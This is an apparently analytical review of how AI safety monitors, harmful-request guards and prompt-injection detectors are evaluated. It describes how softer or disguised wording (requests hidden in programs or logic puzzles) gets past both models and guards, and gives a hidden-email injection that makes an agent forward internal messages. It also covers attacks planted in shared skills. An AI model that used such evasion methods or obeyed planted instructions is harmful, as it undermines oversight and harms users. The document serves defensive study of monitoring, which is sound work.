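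A looser threshold helps more than Karne's summary suggests. Raising the allowed false positive rate tenfold, from 1% to 10%, cuts WildGuard's leaks from 177 to 39 and Qwen3Guard's from 245 to 85. Karne stresses that refused requests remain easier to catch at every threshold, and that the text guards still let through more than a third of the flipped requests on average. But over half of those remaining leaks come from Llama Guard 3.

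The 1% rate depends on which harmless prompts are used to measure it. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the prompts in a second collection of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M. When Karne reset them to flag 1% of that collection, WildGuard's leaks rose from 177 to 258, and the gap between refused and answered requests widened for all seven monitors.

Developers often stack monitors in the hope that one will catch what another misses. When each monitor could flag 1% of harmless prompts, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 108 flipped requests. Because the two monitors raise false alarms on partly different prompts, together they flagged 1.8% of the harmless ones. When allowed to flag 1.8% by itself, gpt-oss-safeguard let through 116, so the second monitor adds little. Under a shared limit of 1%, both thresholds have to be stricter, and the best pair let through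 163, slightly more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Stacking all seven let through 184. Averaging the two monitors' scores reduced that best pair's total to 133, but none of the other 20 pairs beat the best single monitor this way.

Stacking fails mostly because two monitors have to split one small allowance of false alarms. Karne concludes instead that it fails because monitors miss the same kind of requests. Of the 21 pairs, 15 did miss more requests together than they would have if their misses were unrelated, but the excess was never more than 23 requests, and for the best pair it was 14. With unrelated misses, that pair would still have let through 149 requests, barely fewer than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard let through alone.

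### Why the model and its monitors fail together

Gemma and most of these monitors come from different developers, yet they fail on many of the same requests. Karne's explanation is that they all treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so softer wording makes Gemma more likely to answer a harmful request and the monitors more likely to miss it.

Gemma's harm reading fell by an average of 3.8 units between the blunt version of a flipped request and the softer version that Gemma answered. This explains much of the weakness of Latent Guard, which flags a request when the reading is high. If the requests Gemma answers tend to have low readings, Latent Guard will tend to miss them. Text guards have no access to Gemma's activations, but when Karne built a harm reading inside Qwen3Guard in the same way, it also dropped on the flipped requests, by 2.1 units.

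Two readings that fall together might be correlated with the verdict without causing it, so Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's activations directly, a technique called steering. Karne used half of the requests to calculate the average difference between the guard's activations on blunt and on indirect wording. Karne then added that difference to the guard's activations as it processed indirect requests from the other half, leaving the text unchanged. The guard originally flagged 26% of the requests that Gemma had answered. It flagged 91% with half of the difference added and 100% with all of it. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

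In the most telling version of this experiment, Karne found the direction without using harmful text. Karne rewrote 450 harmless prompts at the same three levels, calculated the difference between their blunt and indirect versions, and applied it to the harmful requests. The guard then flagged 96% of them, so a change in style unrelated to harm was enough to change the verdict.

"Explicitness", however, covers several things. The indirect versions are typically 46 tokens long, compared with 20 for the direct versions and 32 for the blunt ones, and many wrap the request in a story or a hypothetical. The harmless rewrites probably share these features, because they came from the same instructions. The guard may therefore be responding to the fictional frame as much as to the directness. The steering experiment also covers only one guard, and Karne did not steer Gemma to see whether it would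 start refusing. The results make a shared cause likely for Qwen3Guard and Gemma, but less certain for the other monitors.

A model that answers a harmful request may still be able to recognise the harm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that general-purpose models often answered questions that they called harmful when asked to classify them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's classification did not match its behaviour on about 30% of prompts, and the mismatch was over half for Mistral Large and Grok-2. These figures also include questions that the models rated harmless but refused. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the finding suggests that a monitor that explicitly assesses whether a request is harmful can catch some of the harmful requests that a similar model would answer. The small gap for gpt-oss-safeguard, the only one of the seven that reasons before its verdict, is consistent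 with this.

### What retraining gained and cost

If a guard relies on wording, training it on the same request in several wordings ought to help. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma answered 105 of those 197 when they were worded indirectly. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of the WildChat prompts. The table gives the catch rate on the 105 answered requests, the false-positive rate on two kinds of harmless prompt, and the average catch rate on 24 test sets from other sources.

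| Training data | Answered requests caught | False positives, indirect wording | False positives, alarming words | Caught in outside test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
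| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on harmful requests in all three wordings nearly closed the gap, but it also taught the guard to flag indirect wording itself, including 16% of indirectly worded harmless prompts. Adding harmless prompts in three wordings to the training data removed most of that error. The guard still tended to flag harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a programmer's question about killing a process. Karne halved the false-positive rate on such prompts by adding similar harmless requests and penalizing departures from the original guard's scores on harmless text, but the rate was still about twelve times that of the original guard.

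A more common remedy for false alarms lowered the guard's catch rates. Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from a benchmark of needless refusals. When the guard was trained on these and the harmful requests in their original wording, its catch rate on answered requests fell to under 4%. When they were added to the training set with both kinds of request in three wordings, that rate was still 91%, but the catch rate on outside test sets fell from 55% to 44%, which erased the earlier gain. On requests that use persuasion, it fell from 36% to under 4%. The added prompts are mostly indirect and close to a harmful subject, so a guard trained on them only with the label "safe" learns to pass attacks in the same style.

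The gain on answered requests is larger than a looser threshold could give. The original Qwen3Guard caught only 68% of the 105 requests even at a 10% false-positive rate, against 89% at 1% after training on both kinds of request. But the same language model wrote the indirect wording in the training set and in the test set, and the guard may have learned something about that model's style. The outside test sets are a fairer guide to how it would do on other people's requests, and there the gain was 11 percentage points. (Even these are less varied than the number 24 implies, because 21 of them are variants of a single benchmark.)

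Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern with larger effects. Training on both kinds of request in three wordings raised its catch rate on answered requests from 5% to 91% and its false-positive rate on harmless prompts with alarming words from 1.6% to 30%. Adding the extra harmless requests and the penalty lowered the false-positive rate to 13%.

### The same guards in front of Qwen3-32B

Karne repeated the main test of the text guards with another target model, Qwen3-32B. It was more compliant than Gemma, answering 482 of the requests when they were worded indirectly, 114 when worded directly and 27 when worded bluntly. The guards still tended to catch refused requests more often than answered ones, but by a smaller margin. With the indirect wording, Llama Guard 3 caught refused requests 3.4 times as often as answered ones, down from 6.4 with Gemma, and for gpt-oss-safeguard the ratio rounded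 to 1.0.

Text guards read only the request, so their verdicts were the same in both tests, and Qwen3Guard again flagged 40% of the indirect requests. That figure and its ratio of 1.4 in front of Qwen3-32B imply that it caught about 36% of the requests Qwen3-32B answered, compared with 26% of those Gemma answered. By the same calculation, Llama Guard 3's rate was about 9% with Qwen3-32B, compared with 4% with Gemma. The rates rose even though the guards had not improved, because the more compliant model, like model A in the invented example, fails on more of the easy cases.

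Leaks went up at the same time. Qwen3Guard let through 293 of Qwen3-32B's 470 flipped requests, compared with 245 for Gemma. Even the best guard let through 195, and an automated grader rated the answers to 186 of those as harmful. Karne did not test probes on Qwen3-32B, so the evidence for the probes' wide gap comes from Gemma alone.

### How far the result extends

The evidence is weakest for blunt requests. Gemma answered only 12 of them, so each one moves a catch rate by 8 percentage points. Latent Guard's 17% catch rate at that level is 2 requests out of 12, and the confidence interval for its ratio runs from 2.2 to 14. The human annotators also had trouble telling direct requests from blunt ones. They usually identified the indirect version as the least explicit (88% and 83% of the time), but put all three versions in the intended order only 38% and 33% of the time, compared with 17%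 for guessing. The contrast between indirect requests and the other two levels is sound, but comparisons between direct and blunt requests are less reliable.

A judge model classified the requests as answered or refused. On a sample of 300 responses, the two annotators agreed almost perfectly with each other, with a kappa of 0.95 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but only moderately with the judge, at 0.60 and 0.63. Most of the disagreements with the judge were over responses it labeled as deflections and the annotators labeled as compliance. Gemma therefore probably answered some of the indirect requests counted as refused, which would put the total above 340. If the monitors miss those requests as often as they miss the other answered ones, the true gap is wider than the published one.

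All seven monitors read only the request. A monitor that also reads the response has more evidence in these cases, because most answers to the indirect requests provided what the original request had asked for. Karne did not test such a monitor, so the finding should not be generalized to all monitors.

The requests were single messages in English. Gemma received them with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A long conversation may reveal an aim that one indirect message hides, or spread it across so many messages that none looks suspicious. Some of the gravest requests are also missing, because Karne dropped 29, most of them biological, that the language model would not rewrite.

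The conditional catch rate also gives the same weight to a request that Gemma answered once in eight tries as to one it answered every time, although the second would do harm far more often. An operator could weight each request by how often the model complies, using the responses that Karne's method already collects. An operator running a different model would have to sample new responses from it.

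## Prompt-injection detectors tested against live models

Karne's harmful requests all came from the user. In a prompt injection, the harmful instructions are in an email, web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent also reads the hidden instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked. The attack is possible because a language model receives the user's instructions and the email as one stream of text. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they don't have to choose a victim.

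Developers try to stop prompt injections with detectors, usually small classifiers that score a text before the agent acts on it. Evaluators test a detector on texts with planted instructions. These texts are all labelled as attacks, but whether one does any harm depends on the model that reads it.

### Labelled attacks that fail

An injection can fail without any detector. The agent may never open the file containing it, may notice the instruction and ignore it, or may try to follow it and fail. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, has a benchmark of 1,804 injections that it chose because they worked on many models. Anthropic reports that on this benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, even without safeguards specific to injection. For most models from other developers, the figure is between 24% and 53%. A detector that flagged all 1,804 injections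 would have a catch rate of 100% whichever model it was protecting, but it would prevent almost no harm if that model were Fable 5.1.

Gray Swan collects the benchmark's attacks in public competitions. Contestants often tailored their attacks to the models they were attacking, so those models tend to do worse on the benchmark. Anthropic leaves them out of its comparison.

### Three detectors in front of two small models

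In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors, ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 (86 million and 22 million parameters), and also checked which attacks worked. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a set of harmless prompts, then kept it fixed for 210 injections planted in emails and tables. Sixty carried scams or misinformation. The other 150, which Biswas calls hijacks, tried to change the form of the model's output, for example by making it answer in another language.

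Biswas then gave the same documents to two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, and asked for summaries. A program checked for success where the output made it obvious, and a judge model decided the other cases. The injections worked 41% of the time on the larger model (95% confidence interval 34% to 48%) and 43% on the smaller one.

| Detector | Caught, of all 210 | Caught, of those that worked on the 7B model | Caught, of those that worked on the 3B model |
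|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | 44% | 40% | 47% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | 5% | 3% | 2% |

The conditional catch rates in the last two columns differ from the overall rate by about four percentage points at most. The detectors let through most of the working attacks, as Biswas stresses, but also most of the failing ones. Karne's monitors, by contrast, did worse on the requests that the model answered.

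### When detection and success are independent

Suppose a model falls for 40% of 200 injections, a detector flags 30% of them, and neither has any bearing on the other.

| | Attack works | Attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Missed | 56 | 84 | 140 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The detector catches 24 of the 80 working attacks, or 30%, the same as its rate over all 200. In general, the catch rate among working attacks is the overall catch rate multiplied by the ratio of the success rate among flagged attacks to the success rate among all attacks. Here both success rates are 40%, so the ratio is 1 and the two catch rates are equal. In Karne's test, blunt wording made the model more likely to refuse and the monitors more likely to flag the attack, so the ratio fell below 1.

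Biswas's results are weaker evidence of independence than they look. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of the harmless documents but only 32% of the attacks. If a detector's flags are close to random, they will be independent of whether attacks succeed, whatever the model does. The smaller Prompt-Guard-2 caught only 11 attacks, three of which worked on one model and two on the other. The evidence therefore rests mainly on the larger Prompt-Guard-2, which flagged 44% of attacks and 14.5% of harmless documents.

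For that detector, 44% of missed attacks and 37% of caught ones worked on the 7B model. Biswas points out that the confidence intervals overlap, but that doesn't show that the rates are equal. With so few attacks, the results are compatible with missed attacks working anywhere from 6 percentage points less often to 20 points more often than caught ones. On the 3B model, missed attacks worked less often than caught ones (41% and 45%), so there is no consistent sign of a gap across the two models.

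The mix of attacks may also have hidden a dependence between detection and attack success. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 caught 78% of the scams and misinformation but only 31% of the hijacks. In a subset of 91 injections, the two groups succeeded about equally often on the 3B model, at 42% and 37%, so catching more of one group hardly affected the conditional catch rate. If detection and success were independent within each group, that rate would fall to about 31% for a model that ignored scams and misinformation but followed hijacks, and rise to about 78% for a model with the opposite weakness.

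The independence may well not hold for stronger models, because they fail to follow injections for different reasons. In the same subset, instructions to write in cipher or in reverse each worked only once in 13 tries, probably because the 3B model could not do the task, and a task's difficulty has little to do with a detector's score. A more capable model could write the cipher, so an attack on it would mostly fail because the model resisted. If training taught the model to recognize the signs detectors look for, the attacks that succeeded would be the ones detectors miss, as with chat requests.

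However, Biswas found that versions of the 91 injections reworded to get lower detector scores worked only 15% to 20% of the time on the 3B model, down from 38.5%. The wording that gave an attack away also helped it work, which would make a detector's catch rate higher on successful attacks than on all attacks. The direction of the effect on a stronger model is therefore hard to predict without running the test.

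### Failed attacks counted as false alarms

*SKILLHARM* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines both of a guard's error rates by the outcome of the attack. Its benchmark covers 879 attacks hidden in skills, which are shared packages of instructions and scripts that agents load for specialised work. After each run, a program checks whether the intended harm has happened. Some attacks cause harm in the same session, and others only when the agent uses the skill again.

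The test used 200 recorded runs. Each guard was a language model that received the task, the skill files and the agent's earlier steps, then decided whether to block each action. Its miss rate is the share of successful attacks it let through, and its false-positive rate is the share of runs with failed attacks that it blocked. On same-session attacks, GPT-5.6 Terra had a miss rate of 4% and a false-positive rate of 42%, while Claude Sonnet 5 had a miss rate of 36% and a false-positive rate of 26%. Both had higher miss rates and lower false-positive rates on delayed attacks.

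Ning and colleagues call the runs in which the attack failed "normal", but these runs also involved a poisoned skill. As with Pramod and colleagues' 947 transcripts, a correct detection counts as a false alarm if the agent would have ignored the instruction. The resulting false-alarm rate is useful to an operator who wants to know how often the guard interrupts work for no benefit, but it doesn't measure how often the guard would interrupt agents using clean skills. It also depends on how the agent avoids harm.

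Suppose a guard blocks 70% of runs in which the agent reads the planted instruction and declines it, and 10% of runs in which the agent never opens the file. Two agents each avoid harm in 70 runs. The first declines the instruction in 50 runs and never opens the file in 20, so the guard blocks 37 runs, a false-positive rate of 53%. The second declines the instruction in 10 runs and never opens the file in 60, so the guard blocks 13, a rate of 19%. The same guard has almost three times the false-positive rate with the first agent, which recognises attacks more often.

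Claude Code with Opus 4.7 explicitly refused in 38% of same-session runs, while OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 did so in 3%. In the delayed attacks, Opus 4.7 did harm in 9.4% of all runs but in 41.5% of the runs in which it used the poisoned file, so much of its apparent safety came from not opening the file. The software around the model also matters. Opus 4.7 did harm in 39.5% of delayed attacks when it ran in OpenCode instead of Claude Code.

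A guard's miss rate also depends on the agent, because agents are vulnerable to different attacks. In the same-session tests, attacks planted in scripts account for about 34% of the successes against Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and 11% of those against Codex with GPT-5.4. A guard that is poor at reading code would therefore have a higher miss rate with Opus 4.7 than with GPT-5.4. Ning and colleagues do not report the guards' results by agent.

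The same study also includes a measure of detection that does not depend on the agent. Two commercial scanners scanned the skills before any agent ran them, and the best configuration detected 56% of the same-session attacks and 69% of the delayed ones.

### A conversation monitor in front of six models

Outcome-based counting can also make a monitor look worse than random. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six defences against jailbreaks, including a monitor that followed four-turn conversations in which an attacker spread a harmful aim over several messages. Of 6,000 conversations with six open-weight models, 2,526 ended with the model complying. The monitor flagged 306 of those (12.1%) and 523 of the other 3,474 (15.1%).

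Pratap and colleagues call the 3,474 conversations clean, but these conversations appear to be failed attacks, in which case flagging one is a correct detection. The monitor flagged only 13.8% of all 6,000 conversations, so it raised few alarms whether or not those flags count as correct. Differences between the models do not explain why it flagged a smaller share of the successful attacks than of the other conversations. If its alarms had been unrelated to success within each model, it would have flagged about 14% of the successful attacks.

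Compliance ranged from 5% of conversations with OLMo-3.1 to 76% with DeepSeek-r1, but the monitor's alarm rate did not follow the same order. It flagged 27% of conversations with Gemma 4, which complied in 21%, and only 13% of those with DeepSeek-r1. Pratap and colleagues call the alarm rate "anti-correlated" with vulnerability, but OLMo-3.1 had both the lowest alarm rate and the lowest compliance. Across all six models the correlation is about 0.1, so an operator could not tell from the number of alarms how often a model complied.

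These figures pool two versions of the monitor, one that scores keywords and one that uses a language model, and the two may behave quite differently. Llama Guard 3 judged whether a model had complied, and human annotators checked only a subset of its labels.

The other five defences were tested against single-message attacks. Four of the models refused all 100 prompts with no defence, so no defence could reduce their compliance further. The other two were Granite 4.1 and Phi-4. With a defence that masks and rewrites parts of the prompt, Granite 4.1's compliance fell from 56% to 28%, while Phi-4's rose from 24% to 36%, though the rise could be chance. The four models that had refused every prompt still complied in 5% to 76% of the longer conversations, so a model's susceptibility also depends on the kind of attack.

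### One developer's safeguard across several models

Anthropic publishes attack success rates for several models with and without its prompt-injection probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. For coding tasks, an automated attacker from Gray Swan trained on 40 scenarios and then made 200 attempts at each of them. The table adds the relative reduction, which is the fraction by which the probes lower the success rate.

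| Model | Success without probes | Success with probes | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, without reasoning | 40.3% | 37.5% | 7% |

(The card dates from September 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November.)

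With probes on, attack success rates are similar for Opus 5 (18.2%) and Sonnet 5 (15.8%). Without probes, nine in ten attacks succeed against Opus 5 and two in ten against Sonnet 5, so the probes account for most of Opus 5's resistance but very little of Sonnet 5's. Anthropic's comment that probes cut success rates "substantially across models" doesn't fit the last two rows.

If the probes flagged the same share of attacks on every model, whether or not the attacks worked, the reduction would be the same in every row. It isn't, so either the probes work better with some models or the attacks that succeed against Sonnet 5 are harder to detect. Sonnet 5 is twice as susceptible without reasoning as with it, yet the probes help it even less, which counts against the idea that attacks are harder to detect when they succeed against a more resistant model. Anthropic does not publish how many failed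 attacks the probes flag, which would help to separate the explanations.

The results in the Fable 5.1 row come mostly from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate classifier for cyberattacks diverted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on Opus 4.8. Attacks therefore succeeded on roughly 89% of the diverted requests and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. These rates are not a fair comparison of the two models, because the classifier chose which requests each received.

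The reduction also depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. The probes cut successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by 77%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt fell only 5%, from 38 to 36. For Opus 5, that number stayed at 40 out of 40. An earlier system card shows a similar limit against a persistent attacker. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, safeguards lowered the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a reduction of 27%.

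The relative reduction is not very informative when attacks rarely succeed. In the September card's tests on graphical interfaces, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 both with and without probes, a reduction of zero. In the browser tests, Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that checks the agent's actions, and the success rate against Sonnet 5 fell from 0.28% to zero, a 100% reduction based on only about three successful attempts.

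## Separating a guard's blocks from the model's own refusals

When a guarded system refuses a harmful request, either the guard or the model may have produced the refusal. Anthropic could tell how much its probes added because it also tested each model without them. Zhang and colleagues, who tested requests rendered as images, got part of this information from the guarded run's responses alone. They calculated the guard's share, the fraction of the system's refusals that the guard produced.

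### Counting blocks and refusals

The guards in this study check each request before it reaches the model. If a guard classifies a request as unsafe, the system returns a fixed refusal message and doesn't send the request to the model. Otherwise the request goes to the model unchanged. A response therefore can't be both a block and a refusal by the model.

The evaluator knows the wording of the fixed message, so a search of the stored responses for exact copies gives the number of blocks. (A search for similar wording would wrongly include some of the model's own refusals.) A judge model then reads the other responses and counts the refusals among them. The formula is:

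guard's share = guard's blocks ÷ (guard's blocks + model's refusals)

In one test, the researchers sent 100 harmful requests to InternVL3-8B, an open-weight model that accepts text and images, with WildGuard in front of it. WildGuard blocked 28 requests, and the model refused 34 of the 72 that reached it. The guard therefore accounted for 28 of the 62 requests that were blocked or refused, or 45%. Of the model's other 38 responses, 35 were harmful and 3 were neither harmful nor refusals.

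### Shares of 0%, 45% and 99%

The attacker had disguised those 100 requests. One disguise splits a request into words, hides them in a Python program and asks the model to complete the program. Another restates the request as a problem in formal logic. Zhang and colleagues tried both disguises on InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, and also sent the same requests undisguised, as images of plain text.

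| What WildGuard read | Model | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program disguise | InternVL3 | 28 | 34 | 45% |
| Program disguise | Pixtral | 28 | 35 | 44% |
| Logic disguise | InternVL3 | 30 | 44 | 41% |
| Logic disguise | Pixtral | 30 | 43 | 41% |
| The request behind the disguise | Both | 98 | about 1 | 99% |
| A placeholder (request in an image) | InternVL3 | 0 | 91 | 0% |
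| A placeholder (request in an image) | Pixtral | 0 | 36 | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that a typical results table would describe all of these settings the same way, as WildGuard in front of a given model. Their claim that a share of 99% cannot occur in deployment is true of these disguised requests, but when they sent the undisguised requests as text, WildGuard blocked all 100, for a share of 100%. An operator whose attackers use plain language could see a share that high.

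The researchers chose this analysis after collecting the data, so they could have picked one that happened to give a striking result. To guard against that, they registered two predictions and tested them on 20 combinations of conditions they had not yet examined. Both predictions held. They also reran the disguised tests from the start and got shares of 40% to 46% when WildGuard read what the attacker sent, and 99% when it read the request behind the disguise. WildGuard's verdict depends only on the text it reads, so its block counts could change little, and the second run is mainly a check on the models' refusals.

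### Requests in a form the guard cannot read

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 were the two text-only guards that blocked none of the image requests. They received only a placeholder telling the model to answer the question shown in the image. They also let through all 200 harmless requests sent as images, including 100 chosen to resemble harmful ones. A guard that misses 100 harmful requests might just be lenient, but if it also gives the same verdict on 200 harmless ones, it has no information about any of them.

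The total number of refusals doesn't show whether the guard or the model refused. When InternVL3 was paired with GuardReasoner-VL, a guard that reads images, the system refused all 100 harmful image requests, and the guard produced 99 of those refusals. With WildGuard, the system still refused 91, but the guard produced none of them. Keeping WildGuard and replacing InternVL3 with Pixtral would reduce refusals to 36.

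Text-only guards are still common. OpenAI's *gpt oss safeguard technical report* describes the company's open-weight guards as text-only. An operator whose model accepts images therefore needs another guard for the images or a step that extracts their text first. Zhang and colleagues did not test text extraction.

### Text that only the evaluator has

The 99% share results from the evaluator's choice of which version of each request the guard reads. A benchmark of disguised attacks usually needs both the original request, so that a judge can tell whether the model fulfilled it, and the disguised version that the attacker sends. If the testing software passes the original to the guard, the guard reads a plain request that no deployed guard would see. In that setup, WildGuard blocked 98 of 100 requests, and harmful answers fell to 1%. When WildGuard read the disguised version instead, harmful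 answers were between 25% and 48%. A reader who saw only the 1% would credit WildGuard with detecting attacks that it mostly misses.

The mistake is easy to make. Zhang and colleagues traced it to the published code of a defence called ECSO, which has only one field for the prompt and so cannot distinguish the two versions. They also read the code of four other testing tools and a widely used benchmark that stores both versions side by side without labelling them. They found no published result inflated by the mistake, so it is a known hazard that has not been shown to cause errors across the field.

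ECSO also gave the largest discrepancy. Instead of blocking requests, it lets the model answer and then asks the model whether its answer is harmful. If the model says yes, ECSO has it describe the attached image, removes the image and asks for a new, harmless answer based on the description. ECSO does nothing without an image, so the researchers measured its effect by attaching an unrelated image of a written caption about a mountain landscape and comparing the results with those for text alone.

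For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the program disguise, attaching the image cut harmful answers by 63 percentage points, from 68% to 5%, when ECSO used the original request. When ECSO used the disguised request, as it would in deployment, the reduction was 3 points and could have been chance.

The 3-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a 13-point reduction to a 7-point increase, and the researchers had collected the two results months apart. When they collected both in a single campaign, the realistic benefit was 11 points (from 65% to 54%), still not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, kept a 28-point benefit against the same disguise. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the logic disguise, the benefit was similar with the original request (24 points) and the disguised one (27 points).

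Zhang and colleagues expected the original request to help ECSO recognise harmful answers. To check, they supplied the request to one step at a time, using InternVL3 and Pixtral. Supplying it only to the step that checks for harm changed the rate of harmful answers by at most 4 points in either direction. Supplying it only to the step that writes the new answer cut the rate by 18 and 26 points for the program disguise. In that step, the model received a plain request instead of a puzzle, along with an instruction to be harmless and ethical. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from giving the model a request that was easier to refuse, rather than from detecting harm.

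### Why a large share can bring little benefit

Operators use a guard to reduce harmful answers, but the guard's share only measures what fraction of refusals came from the guard. WildGuard blocked all 100 undisguised text requests to Qwen3-VL-8B, so its share was 100%. Without a guard, the model gave harmful answers to only 3 of those requests, so WildGuard could have prevented at most 3. The next table gives similar comparisons for undisguised requests to the other two models.

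| Guard | Model | Form of request | Guard's share | Harmful answers, no guard | Harmful answers, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | InternVL3 | Text | 84% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Pixtral | Text | 89% | 45% | 9% |
| WildGuard | InternVL3 | Text | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| WildGuard | Pixtral | Text | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | InternVL3 | Image | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Pixtral | Image | 100% | 60% | 2% |

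GuardReasoner-VL has almost the same share with both models, but it prevented 58 harmful answers per 100 requests with Pixtral and 8 with InternVL3.

Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 text requests in front of each model. This removed 36 of Pixtral's 45 harmful answers but none of InternVL3's five. Those five answers probably came from the same requests with and without the guard, because random sampling was turned off, and all five requests would then be among the 19 that Llama Guard 3 missed. Five requests are too few to prove much, but they fit what Karne found about this guard's catch rate on answered requests.

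*WildGuard* (2024) gives a clearer example, from tests of its guard on 2,000 harmful requests with two versions of the language model Tulu 2. On the more compliant version, the guard cut the rate of successful attacks from 79.8% to 2.4%. On the version with extra safety training, it cut the rate only from 2.3% to 0.7%, because the model already resisted most attacks without the guard.

A guard's share can be higher where it reduces harmful answers less. With the program disguise and InternVL3, WildGuard's share was 45% and harmful answers fell by 9 points, from 57% to 48%, a drop that could have been chance. With the logic disguise and Pixtral, its share was 41%, but harmful answers fell by 20 points, from 51% to 31%.

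Blocking more requests of every kind also raises the share. A guard that blocked everything would have a share of 100% and would be useless. WildGuard had a perfect record on undisguised harmful text, but it also blocked 78 of 100 harmless text requests that resembled harmful ones and 13 of 100 ordinary harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 blocked 10 of the first group and 1 of the second.

### Credit for whichever acts first

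The share favours the guard because the guard acts first. Without a guard, InternVL3 refused 96 of the 100 undisguised text requests. WildGuard blocked all 100 before they reached the model, so it gets credit for all of them. Crediting the model first with the 96 it refused on its own would leave WildGuard with credit for only 4.

The same is true of the disguised requests. WildGuard blocked 28 of the requests that were hidden in programs and sent to InternVL3, but harmful answers fell by only 9. Without the guard, InternVL3 would have handled roughly 19 of the 28 without giving a harmful answer.

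Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they divide responsibility for a disease among its causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* cites an example in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%. If smoking comes first in the calculation, dust is assigned the remaining 10.0%. *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* explains that a cause's share can depend on the order, and that averaging over every possible order removes the ambiguity.

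For WildGuard and InternVL3, that average would be 52 of the 100 refusals, halfway between 100 and 4. It may divide the credit fairly, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to install the guard. That decision depends on how many harmful answers WildGuard prevented, which was 5 per 100 requests.

Measuring that benefit takes a second run without the guard. If there is only one guard in front of one model, every request in that run goes to the model. What "without the guard" means is less clear when several guards work in sequence. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied a gateway that screens an agent's tool calls for prompt injections. Its earlier stages refer borderline inputs (7,453 of 25,000 test prompts) to a small classifier.

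Switching off the classifier changed 674 decisions when the gateway treated the borderline inputs as allowed, subject to its later checks. It changed 135 when those inputs stayed unresolved, which usually led to a block, and 12 when the gateway used its normal fallback of treating a missing verdict as a detection. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then left the classifier on but replaced its verdicts with a constant. Always answering "malicious" changed 12 decisions, and always answering "benign" changed 140, so the classifier's verdicts could affect only 152 decisions.

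All 152 of those inputs were attacks, so always answering "malicious" did slightly better than the real classifier. A standard comparison with the classifier on and off could still have credited it with detecting 673 attacks, although most of those detections were due to how the gateway handled its absence. (The remaining change was a false alarm that disappeared when the classifier was off.) Of 19 layered defences the researchers surveyed, 16 have evaluations that measure each part's contribution by removing or isolating it, and only one has a full explanation of what happens to the inputs the missing part would have judged.

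### What the judge model decides

The number of blocks is exact, but a judge decides which of the model's responses count as refusals. In the program disguise test, where WildGuard's share was 45%, a separate judgment of harm found that 13 of InternVL3's 34 refusals were also harmful, which can happen when a model declines and then partly answers. If only the other 21 count as refusals, WildGuard's share rises to 28 out of 49, or 57%. For this disguise, Zhang and colleagues' statement that the guard produced a minority of the refusals therefore depends on counting such responses as refusals. For the logic disguise, the share stays below half either way.

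When the judge scored the same responses again, its refusal counts changed by no more than one point. The judge is therefore consistent, but it may still be wrong. Different judges can disagree widely about harm. Replacing GPT-5 nano with GPT-5 mini as the judge lowered one measured rate of harmful answers from 83% to 68% on the same responses.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Attacks written in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by keyword matching, but only 2.7% when scored by a language model with detailed instructions. Keyword matching usually looks for stock refusal phrases, so it can count a confused answer or a refusal in another language as a success.

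The judge may also refuse to score a harmful response. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) separates these refusals from real verdicts. Counting them as harmless would make any defence look better than it is.

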